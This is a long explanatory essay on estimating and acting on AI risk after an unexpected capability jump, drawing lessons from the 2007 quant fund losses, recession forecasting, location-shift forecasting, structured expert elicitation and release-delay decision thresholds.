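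The managers' quick diagnosis was probably right about the main cause but incomplete. In 2007 Khandani and Lo wrote that some professionals already knew what had happened, and they withdrew that claim a year later in a second paper. Using records of individual trades, Khandani and Lo (2008) found signs that the selling had begun in July and that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had pulled back starting on August 8. Their evidence is indirect because they never saw the funds' own records.

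### What "25-sigma" says about a model

Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said that the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often such losses would occur if daily returns followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. A loss of at least 2 standard deviations would occur on about one trading day in 44, one of at least 5 about once in 14,000 years, and one of at least 25 about once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. The chance of a 25-standard deviation loss on a given day is about the same as that of winning 21 or 22 lotteries in a row, each with odds of 1 in 2.5 million.

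When something happens that was almost impossible according to a model, the best explanation is that the model is wrong. Nassim Taleb uses Bayes' rule to make this argument in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). His example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 and whose partners blamed a "10 sigma" (10 standard deviation) event. An alternative model can be a better explanation even if such events are also rare under it. For example, a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has the same general shape as the normal distribution but much fatter tails. With the same standard deviation, it produces a daily loss of 25 standard deviations about once in 300 years. After one such loss, even someone who had favoured the normal distribution by a million to one should abandon it.

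Dowd and colleagues go too far when they say that fatter tails would make no practical difference. A fat-tailed distribution would produce such a day once in 300 years, which is rare but possible. Several such days in a row are harder to explain. If the days were independent, the same distribution would produce two in a row about once in 22 million years. Khandani and Lo suggest that the size of ordinary moves may jump at times. If it rose fivefold in a crisis, a move of 25 standard deviations by the old measure would be only 5 by the new one.

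The number also depends on the period used to measure ordinary moves. The worst day for Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy was about 5.5 times its 2006 standard deviation. Goldman's fund held different shares, so the two figures needn't match, but the "25" reflects Goldman's estimate of normal conditions as much as the market. Viniar seems to have accepted part of this when he said the experience "makes you reassess how big the extreme moves can be".

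The same reasoning applies to much smaller surprises. The fat-tailed distribution is about 97 times as likely as the normal one to produce a result at least 4 standard deviations above average. A team that had given fat tails a 5% chance should raise that to about 84% after one such result. In the earlier invented example, the model's 10-month lead over its trend was 4 standard deviations. Evaluators who see a lead that large should therefore question their estimate of ordinary scatter before they announce that the trend has broken.

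### How often economists see a recession coming

Fund managers had to explain a shock after it hit them, whereas economists try to warn of one in advance. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12%. The table shows the results for the average of private forecasters' predictions.

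| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, of 153 | False alarms, in 1,153 other years | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

Forecasters usually noticed that something was wrong, but they didn't lower their forecasts enough. Between April and October of the year before the recession, they lowered them in 134 of the 153 cases. In October of the recession year, they were still predicting growth in 35 cases.

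The forecasters also tended to revise their forecasts gradually. After revising a forecast by 1 point between October and April, they revised it by another 0.35 points on average in the same direction by the following October. If they had used all their information at once, the first revision would not have predicted the second. The pattern weakened in recession years, when forecasters moved faster, though still too slowly to avoid large errors. The average forecast can lag even when individual forecasters overreact.

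An and colleagues suggest three explanations. Forecasters may lack good enough data and models, they may fear the embarrassment of a false alarm more than they value a correct warning, or they may be reluctant to accept news that contradicts their view. An and colleagues can't determine from their study which matters most. Forecasters also missed strong booms, which is some evidence that they weren't only avoiding bad news.

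The figure of 5 out of 153 makes forecasters look worse than they were. Suppose an economist sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. The economist publishes the average, growth of 1.5%, and if a recession comes, the study counts it as missed. Yet the 30% might have been perfectly calibrated. An evaluation team that reports only its most likely outcome, such as "the model cannot do this", also leaves out the probability it gave to other outcomes.

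Checking private forecasts against the International Monetary Fund's would have helped very little. In forecasts made in April of the year before each recession, the IMF missed 147 of the 153 recessions and private forecasters missed 148. The correlation between their errors was above 0.9. If AI developers and outside evaluators use the same benchmarks and read the same reports, their agreement may be similarly weak evidence that they are right.

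### Forecasting after the average has moved

Some of these errors can be reduced without predicting the shock. Clements and Hendry (2008) argue in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* that the most damaging change for a forecasting model is a location shift, a lasting move in the average of whatever it predicts. Many economic models assume the economy will return to its old average, so after a shift they keep predicting a return that doesn't happen and repeatedly err in the same direction.

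In 1984, British banks began paying interest on current accounts, which gave people a new reason to keep money there. A model that had worked for almost a decade then predicted that the amount of money people held, adjusted for inflation, would fall when it was rising faster than ever recorded. When Clements and Hendry changed the same model to predict from recent changes instead of the old average, the bias disappeared.

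A simple case shows why this works. Suppose a quantity varies randomly around an average with variance s², and the average then moves by d and stays there. After the shift, a forecaster can choose between two simple predictions.

- The old average will be wrong by d plus the new noise. The expected squared error is d² + s².
- The latest observation already includes d, so the shift cancels out. But it contains its own noise as well, so the expected squared error is s² + s², or 2s².

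The latest observation is the better forecast when |d| is larger than s, and the old average is better when |d| is smaller. This follows because expected squared error equals variance plus squared bias. Clements and Hendry (2010) use this rule to assess forecasts in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*.

Suppose a company usually receives 20 reports a month of attackers misusing its AI model, with a standard deviation (s) of 5. After a new release, the average jumps by 12 (d) to 32. Predicting 20 now has an expected squared error of 144 + 25 = 169, compared with 50 for predicting last month's figure. Switching to last month's figure therefore cuts the typical error from about 13 reports to about 7. If the average had risen only to 23, predicting 20 would have been better, with an expected squared error of 34 against 50.

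In practice the company doesn't know whether the jump will last. The next table adds a third option, a forecast halfway between the old average and last month's figure.

| Forecast for next month | No shift | Lasting rise of 3 | Lasting rise of 12 | Rise of 12 for last month only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old average | 25 | 34 | 169 | 25 |
| Last month's figure | 50 | 50 | 50 | 194 |
| Halfway between them | 31 | 34 | 67 | 67 |

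The halfway forecast never does very badly. For a rise of 12, it has the lowest expected squared error of the three if the company thinks the rise has between about a 29% and an 88% chance of lasting. The old average is best below that range, and last month's figure is best above it. Once the company has several months of data from after the shift, it can do better still by averaging them. Four months would reduce the expected squared error to about 31.

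None of these methods would have predicted the jump itself. Clements and Hendry claim only that forecasters can avoid a long run of similar errors afterwards. The method also suits lasting shifts better than brief shocks. For example, in August 2007, a fund that expected Thursday's loss to repeat on Friday would have been wrong by 35 percentage points.

For a quantity that normally grows, such as a capability score, forecasters can keep the old trend and add the latest error to it. Economists call this an intercept correction. If a new model is 7 months ahead of the trend, the corrected forecast puts the next model 7 months ahead too, and a correction of half the error puts it 3.5 months ahead.

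The right choice also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Clements and Hendry describe a test of the Norwegian central bank's economic model against simpler methods. Over a single period of 12 quarters, the bank's model did best and a method that relied heavily on the latest changes did worst. When the researchers divided that period into three parts and started new forecasts in each, the ranking reversed. The method that relied on the latest changes could adapt at each restart, but its noise built up over the longer forecast. A team might reasonably use a corrected forecast for the next AI model but put little trust in it for two years ahead.

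A better forecast also isn't necessarily a better explanation. Last month's figure doesn't explain why attacks increased or what would reduce them. Clements and Hendry note that a model may forecast badly after a shift and still be right about the effects of a policy. In the water-utility example, the team's map of the utility's network would still be of some use even if the estimate of what AI can do were outdated.

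### Adjusting a model by judgment

Clements and Hendry note that economic forecasters often adjust their models' results by hand. They argue that this can help because some adjustments work like intercept corrections, which shift a forecast to offset the model's recent errors. But a correction based on only one or two recent errors also brings their noise into the forecast.

Banks faced a similar problem in 2020, when the pandemic broke the links between unemployment and missed payments that many of their models used to estimate loan losses. Unemployment soared in some countries, but governments supported incomes and lenders let many borrowers postpone payments. Banks used judgment to adjust the models' results, and they call these adjustments overlays. Some large banks later released part of their loss reserves because losses were lower than they had feared. That alone doesn't show whether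 the overlays were accurate, since the reserves combined the models' estimates with the overlays.

A bank can tell whether an overlay helped only if it recorded the model's prediction and the staff's adjustment separately. Suppose a model predicts losses of $900 million, staff subtract $300 million because of government support, and actual losses are $500 million. The overlay reduced the error from $400 million to $100 million. If staff had instead added $300 million because they feared a deeper recession, the overlay would have raised the error to $700 million.

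The bank also needs to know the reason for an adjustment to decide when to remove it. An adjustment for government support should shrink as the support ends. If the bank refits its model to pandemic data and keeps the adjustment, it may count the same effect twice.

### Correcting an old estimate of AI risk

An evaluation team could treat an expert's change to an old risk estimate as an overlay. In the water-utility case, the team would record the 2% estimate for model A, the adjustment for model B, and the reason for the adjustment. If the expert made the adjustment because B solved 39 of the 40 challenges, and B then fails on realistic copies of the utility's software, the team knows which adjustment to reconsider. Without that record, the next reviewer sees only the combined number and may anchor on it.

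Intercept correction is harder to transfer, because it needs a recent observation of the quantity being forecast. There is no monthly count of AI-assisted attacks on water utilities that the team could use to decide whether to raise its 2% estimate to 5% or 30%. Intercept correction can improve a forecast of the next model's score, but the team still has to rely on the threat model to get from that score to a probability of harm.

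Squared error is also a poor measure for threat assessments, because it penalizes an underestimate no more than an overestimate of the same size. A bank that sets aside too much money can release it later, but a developer that underestimates a dangerous model may be unable to undo the harm.

The funds' risk models treated each fund as though it were trading alone, and many capability tests similarly have one model attack one target. If thousands of attackers gained the same ability at once, they could find flaws faster than defenders could repair them, and each attack might succeed more often than it did in testing. A team could score every test correctly and still underestimate the danger unless it also estimated how many people would use the model to attack and how quickly defenders could respond.

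## Which ways of questioning experts give calibrated answers about the unprecedented?

When there is no record of past harm to count, a team has to ask people for probabilities, and the way it asks affects the answers. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining, checking and combining experts' probability estimates. The aim is to treat opinions with some of the care scientists give to measurements, which can include testing the experts.

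One of the longest trials took place on Montserrat, an island in the West Indies. Its volcano became restless in 1995, and scientists disagreed about whether the bursts of steam and ash meant that a deadly explosion was coming, as the risk consultant Willy Aspinall recalled in a 2010 *Nature* article (quoted in Curry, 2015). The advisers came from different specialties, and their involvement rose and fell during the crisis. They adopted a method devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke and used it during an eruption that lasted more than two decades. Resources' *The Cooke Method* reports Aspinall's view that trying to force a consensus can be counterproductive, and that it is better to measure the uncertainty and build it into the decision.

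Scientists on Montserrat managed to run such a procedure in a real emergency, but its long use there doesn't prove that the probabilities were right. They could also return to similar questions as the eruption continued and compare their answers with what the volcano had done, which a team assessing catastrophic harm from AI can't do.

### Scoring the experts first

Cooke's classical model uses two sets of questions (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*). The questions of interest are the ones analysts can't answer from data. The seed questions come from the same field, and the analysts know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.

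For every question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it lies below the high one. The low and high values therefore form a 90% range. Over many seed questions, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the low values, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high values. The calibration score compares these expected shares (p) with the observed ones (s):

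calibration = probability that a χ² variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2N × Σ s ln(s ÷ p)

N is the number of seed questions, and the sum covers the four intervals. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a pattern at least this far from the expected one.

Experts could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also measures how informative the ranges are:

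information = Σ p ln(p ÷ r)

Here r is the share of the plausible range that falls within each interval. The analyst usually takes the plausible range from the panel's lowest and highest values, includes the true answer if known, and adds a 10% margin. If that range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76. The analyst averages these scores over the questions.

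An expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score, divided by the sum of those products for the whole panel. The analyst can set a minimum calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight. In a teaching example from TU Delft's *3.3.2 Computing performance-based weights (2)*, a minimum of 0.05 leaves only three of the seven experts with any weight. Cooke (2008) reports in *Response to discussants* that Aspinall prefers a minimum low enough for every expert to get some weight.

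Suppose a panel has two experts, Iris and Tom, and ten seed questions. One true answer falls outside Iris's 90% ranges, as expected, and the rest fall about evenly above and below her middle values. Her calibration score is 0.68 and her information score is 1.0. Tom gives narrower ranges, so his information score is higher, at 1.5. The table shows how his weight depends on the number of true answers that fall outside his ranges.

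| True answers outside Tom's ranges | Calibration | Calibration × information | Tom's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 60% |
| 4 of 10, two above and two below | 0.10 | 0.15 | 18% |
| 4 of 10, all above | 0.008 | 0.012 | 2% |

If Tom misses only once, his narrow ranges earn him more influence than Iris has. If he misses four times, he loses most of that influence. He would lose even more under a simple count of misses, since accurate 90% ranges miss four or more out of ten only about 1.3% of the time. The last row shows what to expect from someone who assumed an old trend would continue before a jump broke it.

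An expert can't make up for poor calibration by being more precise. Colson and Cooke note in *Expert elicitation* that calibration scores typically vary by a factor of about 10,000 within a panel of five, whereas a twofold difference in information, the measure of precision, is already noteworthy. In the 33 professional studies they cover, from 2006 to 2015, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. A team that relies only on its most respected specialist therefore takes a considerable risk.

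### Do the weights work on other questions?

Weights based on a panel's seed questions tend to perform well on those same questions. The weighted panel beat a panel with equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and scored both panels on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. On this test, the weighted panel won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result that lopsided less than 0.1% of the time.

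The weighted panel won because its answers were more informative. On held-out questions, its information score was about double the equally weighted panel's, but its calibration score was only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small because individual experts' scores differ by much more. It may matter more in a threat assessment, where a range that is too narrow can leave out the dangerous outcome. A team would be wise to calculate both versions and be suspicious if only the weighted one is reassuring.

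Across studies, the weighted panel's combined score on held-back questions ranged from 0.44 times the equally weighted panel's at worst to 7.5 times at best.

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Robert Clemen asked how well the method performs beyond the "seed" questions used to set the weights, and whether it encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 21% of the time.

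Cooke objected that this test is biased against weighting, because removing any answer favours whoever predicted it badly. Colson and Cooke give an example in which one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and together they put the chance of tails at 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, so the panel gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. If the analyst removes a head instead, the panel gives it the same 32% chance.

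In his 2008 reply, Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 larger studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. The comparisons weren't fully independent, because each panel supplied two, but they are better evidence than Clemen's test, and the later analysis agrees with them. The evidence favors Cooke's view that skill on some seed questions carries over to others. No one in this debate could check whether it carries over to the questions of interest, because the true answers to those usually never become known.

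### Seed questions from before the jump

After a capability jump, that untested step becomes the main weakness. Suppose the water-utility team gives two evaluators ten seed questions about models from A's generation. A veteran who has studied those models for years earns 87% of the weight, and a newcomer earns 13%. The veteran puts the chance that model B finds an unknown flaw in the remote-access software at 5%, and the newcomer at 40%. The weighted estimate is about 10%, compared with 22.5% under equal weights. If the veteran's 5% reflects what the older models could do, the procedure has given outdated knowledge most of the weight, even though neither evaluator saw the old estimate of 2%.

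The team can reduce this problem by basing seed questions on the new model. One colleague runs B on new tests and keeps the results secret until the experts have predicted them. The team then scores each expert's predictions against the results. This could take days, whereas experts on volcanoes or climate may wait years for an answer. Comparing each person's scores on old and new seed questions would also show whose knowledge is out of date.

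One weakness of sealed tests is that results from one model aren't independent. Suppose an expert believes that B can't keep to a plan for more than an hour, and six of the ten tests depend on that. If the belief is wrong, the expert may miss all six, and the calibration score will count one mistake as six. Excluding that expert permanently would be unwise, because they may correct the mistake within a minute of learning about it. The team could use one set of sealed tests as feedback and a later set to determine the experts' weights.

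Ten questions is also a small number. Colson and Cooke found that experts' weights were unstable when calculated from less than about 70% of the available seed questions. If the whole panel does badly on the new questions, weighting the experts equally is probably safer than ranking them by performance.

Sealed tests cover only what the model can do, and there are few useful seed questions about how attackers and defenders would behave. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortage in forecasting advanced AI, where few predictions can be checked yet. An expert's record of predicting test scores well is a reason to trust their predictions about test scores. If the team also trusts that expert's estimate of the probability of a disaster, it should state openly that this is a judgment.

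### The IDEA protocol and Delphi panels

A team without good seed questions can still control how its experts exchange information. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") doesn't require scores for past performance. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues set out the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*.

1. Each expert studies the question and gives a private estimate.
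2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates, and the experts discuss their evidence and what they think the question means.
3. Each expert gives a second private estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

Each expert estimates the probability of an event by giving the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then a best guess. When estimating a quantity, such as the number of flaws a model will find in a week, the expert also states how likely the range is to contain the true value.

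Suppose five evaluators estimate the chance that B can supply the gang's missing skill at 5%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 60%. In discussion, they learn that the one who said 60% counted flaws in any of the utility's software, and that the one who said 5% hasn't seen B recover from errors. Their second estimates are 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%. The average falls only from 26% to 25%, but the evaluators are now answering the same question and share more of the evidence.

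The wording of a question can greatly change experts' answers. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Two evaluators with the same beliefs about a model may disagree about whether it "can find flaws" if one takes the phrase to mean "once in a hundred attempts" and the other takes it to mean "reliably".

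A Delphi panel gives estimates in rounds, usually by questionnaire with anonymous feedback, and often aims for agreement. Anonymity can protect junior members from pressure, but repeated feedback can pull people towards the middle without giving them a reason to change their estimates. Suppose a panel gives 2%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 40%, and the two high estimates come from the only people who have read the new model's transcripts. If they move to 5% because most others are there, the panel will look more certain, but its estimates will no longer reflect what those two learned from the transcripts. Hemming and colleagues therefore use discussion to share evidence and clear up ambiguity, and leave disagreement in the final result. They cite evidence that adding one discussion to a standard Delphi process improves accuracy.

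That approach would also help with the problem in Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey, where follow-up conversations might have either clarified answers or biased them. The company could have kept the private answers staff gave before and after those conversations, and questioned the reassuring answers as closely as the alarming ones.

The IDEA protocol has done well in a direct test. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people with varying expertise to eight groups and asked them to predict 14 future measurements and events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, and discussion followed by a second round improved them further. Hemming and colleagues also cite studies in many fields in which seniority, self-rating and peer recommendations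 didn't predict good judgment. A mixed panel is therefore a better choice than a few famous experts. But the reef has regular monitoring programmes, so the experiment is weaker evidence about events with no precedent.

Calibration also depends on how the analyst combines the experts' ranges. If one expert expects 10 to 20 successful attacks and another expects 60 to 70, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 35 to 45, which neither considers likely. Averaging their full probability distributions keeps both possibilities. Averaged ranges failed a standard calibration test in 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed.

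IDEA is also slow. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the elicitation. An AI developer that wants to use IDEA soon after a jump should recruit the panel and draft the questions before the model exists.

### Counting evidence against each explanation

Intelligence agencies have tried to structure how analysts reason. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. The analyst then rates how consistent each item is with each explanation, from −2 to 2, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop analysts from looking only for support for their preferred answer.

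Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 British analysts. Half used the technique after a half-day of training, and the other half used any approach they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 clues about him. The right answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

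| | Trained in the technique | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' sizes | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how informative each clue was | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was to its assumptions | 60% | 4% |

The training changed how people worked but made no clear difference to how often they were right. Ignoring the tribes' sizes was a serious mistake, because someone who weighed all 12 clues perfectly but forgot that the Acanda were only 5% of the population would have chosen the Acanda, the least likely of the four. Similarly, an evaluator deciding whether a surprising score reflects a leaked answer or a real gain in skill needs to consider how common leaks are.

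The scoring rule can also discard useful evidence. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compares an explanation rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 with one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The technique ranks the second higher because it counts only the negative ratings. Among the same 50 analysts, the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate than the trained group's. Mandel and colleagues also adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey basic rules, such as that the chances of the four tribes must add up to 100%, and then averaged them across analysts. This reduced the average error by 61%.

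The experiment was small, and the analysts had an average of only 14 months' experience. The task supplied all four explanations, so the experiment couldn't show whether the table helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. An evaluation team might still use such a table as a checklist, but it has little reason to use the totals to judge which explanation is most likely.

### From benchmark scores to risk estimates

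In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to estimate how test scores relate to real harm. They studied one step of an imagined attack on a large American company, the step where a criminal group develops and installs malicious software. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. Security experts saw five challenges from the Cybench benchmark in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each challenge, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model that could solve that challenge but none harder.

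The answers suggested that the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest challenges would raise it to 40–65%. Only seven experts answered all the questions, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misunderstanding what they were estimating.

The experts worked in two separate groups. Group A thought that a model able to solve hard challenges would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that the same model would add little, because real attacks are messier than isolated puzzles. On the fourth challenge, the group averages were 52% and 34% before discussion and 58% and 33% after it, so the gap widened from 18 points to 25. With three people in one group and two in the other, this could easily be chance. Running two groups was still useful, because a single group might have settled on either view without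 revealing how much its estimates depended on it.

Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of the same kind won't settle the disagreement. They recommend tests closer to the real task, such as trials that compare attackers with and without a model. The groups at least identified what they disagreed about, which is more useful to a team than an average of 48%.

The study also shows that an elicitation tied to a benchmark can't distinguish between models that have saturated it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran. The 2025 estimates would put such a model at the top of the scale, along with every stronger model. A team would need a new elicitation based on harder tests, even if the experts had been right the first time.

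Other researchers have tried to replace the human panel with a language model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model gives estimates in the roles of experts from many disciplines, and the researchers average the results. In their checks, the model's estimates followed the difficulty of Cybench tasks and rose with the capability of the AI in the scenario. They also compared its trends with those of human groups. These checks show that the estimates move in sensible directions, but such estimates can still be too low by a factor of five.

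Simulated panels are cheap and fast, which is attractive when a new model has just arrived. But ten roles played by one language model share its training data and probably many of its mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between ten people. The language model may also have learned mostly from material written before the jump. It is probably most useful for finding ambiguous questions before the human experts see them.

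### Keeping the old figure out of the new estimate

Murray and colleagues showed their experts the 25% baseline before asking for any estimates. The experts needed a reference point to judge how much AI would add, but the figure may also have anchored their estimates. Some participants also reported feeling inclined to raise their answer for each new challenge because the challenges came in order of difficulty. Presenting the challenges in random order would have reduced this tendency.

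Several steps should reduce anchoring in a new threat assessment, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Give a private estimate before seeing the old figure | Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background data until after the first round, because experts can anchor on it. The reef study tested the protocol as a whole, not this step. |
| Give the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess | Experiments found that the four-part question format reduces overconfidence, which is a related but different problem. |
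| Give reasons for the opposite answer | Experiments found that it makes people less likely to dismiss conflicting evidence. They didn't measure the pull of a starting number. |
| Use assessors who have never seen the old figure | None of these studies tested it. |

The evidence on opposite answers comes from research that Dhami and colleagues cite, including a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which people imagined how they would have reacted if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way. An evaluator who thinks B is safe could ask, "If B had failed this test, would I have accepted the result as proof that it was weak?" If the answer is yes, it is hard to justify dismissing B's success as unimportant.

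Fresh assessors can't anchor on an estimate they don't know, so the argument for using them is strong even without a trial. But they may lack knowledge that the previous team had. They can work from the old threat model and test records with the probabilities removed, and the previous assessors can join the discussion after the first private estimates. In a small company, where everyone may already know that the last estimate was 2%, some of the assessors would have to come from outside.

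A team could use its sealed results to check whether hiding the older model's score helps. For each test, it would show model A's score to a random half of the assessors before they predict model B's. Suppose A solved 10% of a set of tasks and B solved 70%. If the assessors who saw A's score predict 35% on average and the others predict 55%, seeing the score added 20 points of error. On a test where B scored only 15%, seeing A's score would probably have helped. After a few dozen such predictions, the team would have some evidence about when a baseline helps or harms its judgment.

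## What should a team decide while the new assessment is unfinished?

A team can make a sensible decision before it knows how dangerous a model is, provided it separates its estimate of the risk from its choice of action. The estimate depends on evidence about the model, while the choice also depends on the downsides of a delay and how much harm the delay would prevent.

Evaluators spoil an estimate when they adjust it to influence a decision. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous but reports 20% so that managers will take it seriously. Managers who notice the habit will discount the next figure, and nobody can check the evaluator's calibration, because the 20% wasn't what the evaluator believed. Lowering the figure to 1% to protect a launch date does similar damage.

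### How likely must the threat be?

Let p be the probability that the new threat is real and H the average harm from releasing the model now if it is. The expected harm is then p × H. If a delay would cost C and avert a share r of the harm, it is worthwhile when

p > C ÷ (r × H)

Suppose delaying model B for three months would lose 1 unit of value, the harm would be 200 units, and the delay would avert a quarter of it. The threshold for delaying is then 1 ÷ (0.25 × 200), or 2%. In the earlier elicitation example, a veteran put the chance that B could find the flaw the gang needs at 5%, and a newcomer put it at 40%. Both figures are above 2%, so the team can delay the release without first deciding who is right.

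H has to be an average over all possible outcomes, including those in which the gang never attacks. Using only the most likely outcome can be a serious mistake. If there is a 90% chance that the harm would be 20 units and a 10% chance that it would be 1,820, the average is 200. A team that used 20 would set its threshold at 20%, ten times too high.

The value of r depends on what happens during the delay. If nobody improves the safeguards or repairs any software in those three months, the team may only have postponed the harm. The value also depends on when a rival releases a similar model. Suppose harm would build up evenly over the year defenders need to catch up, and attackers would switch to the rival's model as soon as it was available.

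| When a similar rival model appears | Share of harm averted (r) | Threshold for a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| After the delay ends | 25% | 2% |
| After one month | 8% | 6% |
| After four days | 1% | 46% |
| Already available | 0% | No probability is high enough |

A small r for one company is a reason to seek an agreement or a common rule. The last row seems to justify releasing anything that a competitor has already released, but every developer can make the same argument about the others. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models ready. If only one waits, it averts no harm. If both wait three months, they lose 2 units in total and avert a quarter of the harm, so waiting is worthwhile at probabilities above 4%. Developers also have a commercial interest in believing that rivals are close behind, so a team should record its estimate of when rivals' models will appear and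 later check it against the actual dates.

The same calculation works for measures that cost less than a delay. A filter that costs 0.1 units and averts half the harm is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%.

### When nobody can defend a probability

Sometimes experts don't know the probabilities, can't agree on them, or disagree about how an action would lead to a result. Analysts call this deep uncertainty. One response is robust decision-making, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed. Analysts list the options and many plausible futures, work out how each option would do in each future, and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them. They then study the futures in which it fails and try to improve the option.

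The next table gives invented costs for three options in each of three futures. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option in the same future.

| Option for three months | B is harmless | B is dangerous and attackers have nothing like it | B is dangerous and attackers have a similar model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release B to everyone | 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
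| Give B only to selected defenders | 1 | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| Give B to nobody | 2 | 150 | 160 | 60 |

Giving B to selected defenders has the smallest worst-case regret. It does badly when attackers already have a similar model, because most defenders still lack one. The team could improve the plan by deciding in advance to widen access as soon as a comparable model appears elsewhere.

The method's weakness is that someone has to choose the futures. A team that leaves out the third one won't see what is wrong with the plan, and a team that adds far-fetched ones can make almost any option look reckless. It helps to work backwards from the table to the probability at which the choice would change. If the third future is impossible, limiting access beats full release when the second has a probability above about 1%. If the third has a 30% chance, that threshold rises to about 10%. People who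 can't agree on the second future's probability may still agree that it is well above 10%.

### Treating a model as dangerous by default

Provisional classification means treating a model as having a dangerous capability until evidence shows that it does not. Two companies did this in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections meant for models that could help people who have basic training make biological weapons, although it had not established that Opus 4 could do this. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "high" capability in biology and chemistry, also without definitive evidence.

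A model's capability label has consequences under company policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that a model with a "high" capability must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment. A model with a "critical" capability needs those safeguards even during development. METR found that nine of the twelve developers with published policies in December 2025 had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

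Anthropic took the same approach to Mythos Preview's biological safeguards in April 2026. Under its current policy, uncertainty about the cause of faster progress also counts towards crossing the threshold for automated research.

Such defaults matter most when a team learns very little from its tests, as in the first invented example, where B's pass barely changed the estimate. Whatever the test result, a company that requires proof of danger would release B, and one that requires proof of safety would restrict it.

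A provisional label can easily become permanent, because showing what a model can't do gets harder as models improve. When a team applies the label, it should therefore write down what evidence would justify removing it and when the team will look for that evidence. For B, the evidence might be independent testers repeatedly failing to find hidden flaws in realistic copies of the utility's software.

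### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a defensive programme. It notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to keep the model from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic provided usage credits, donated $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

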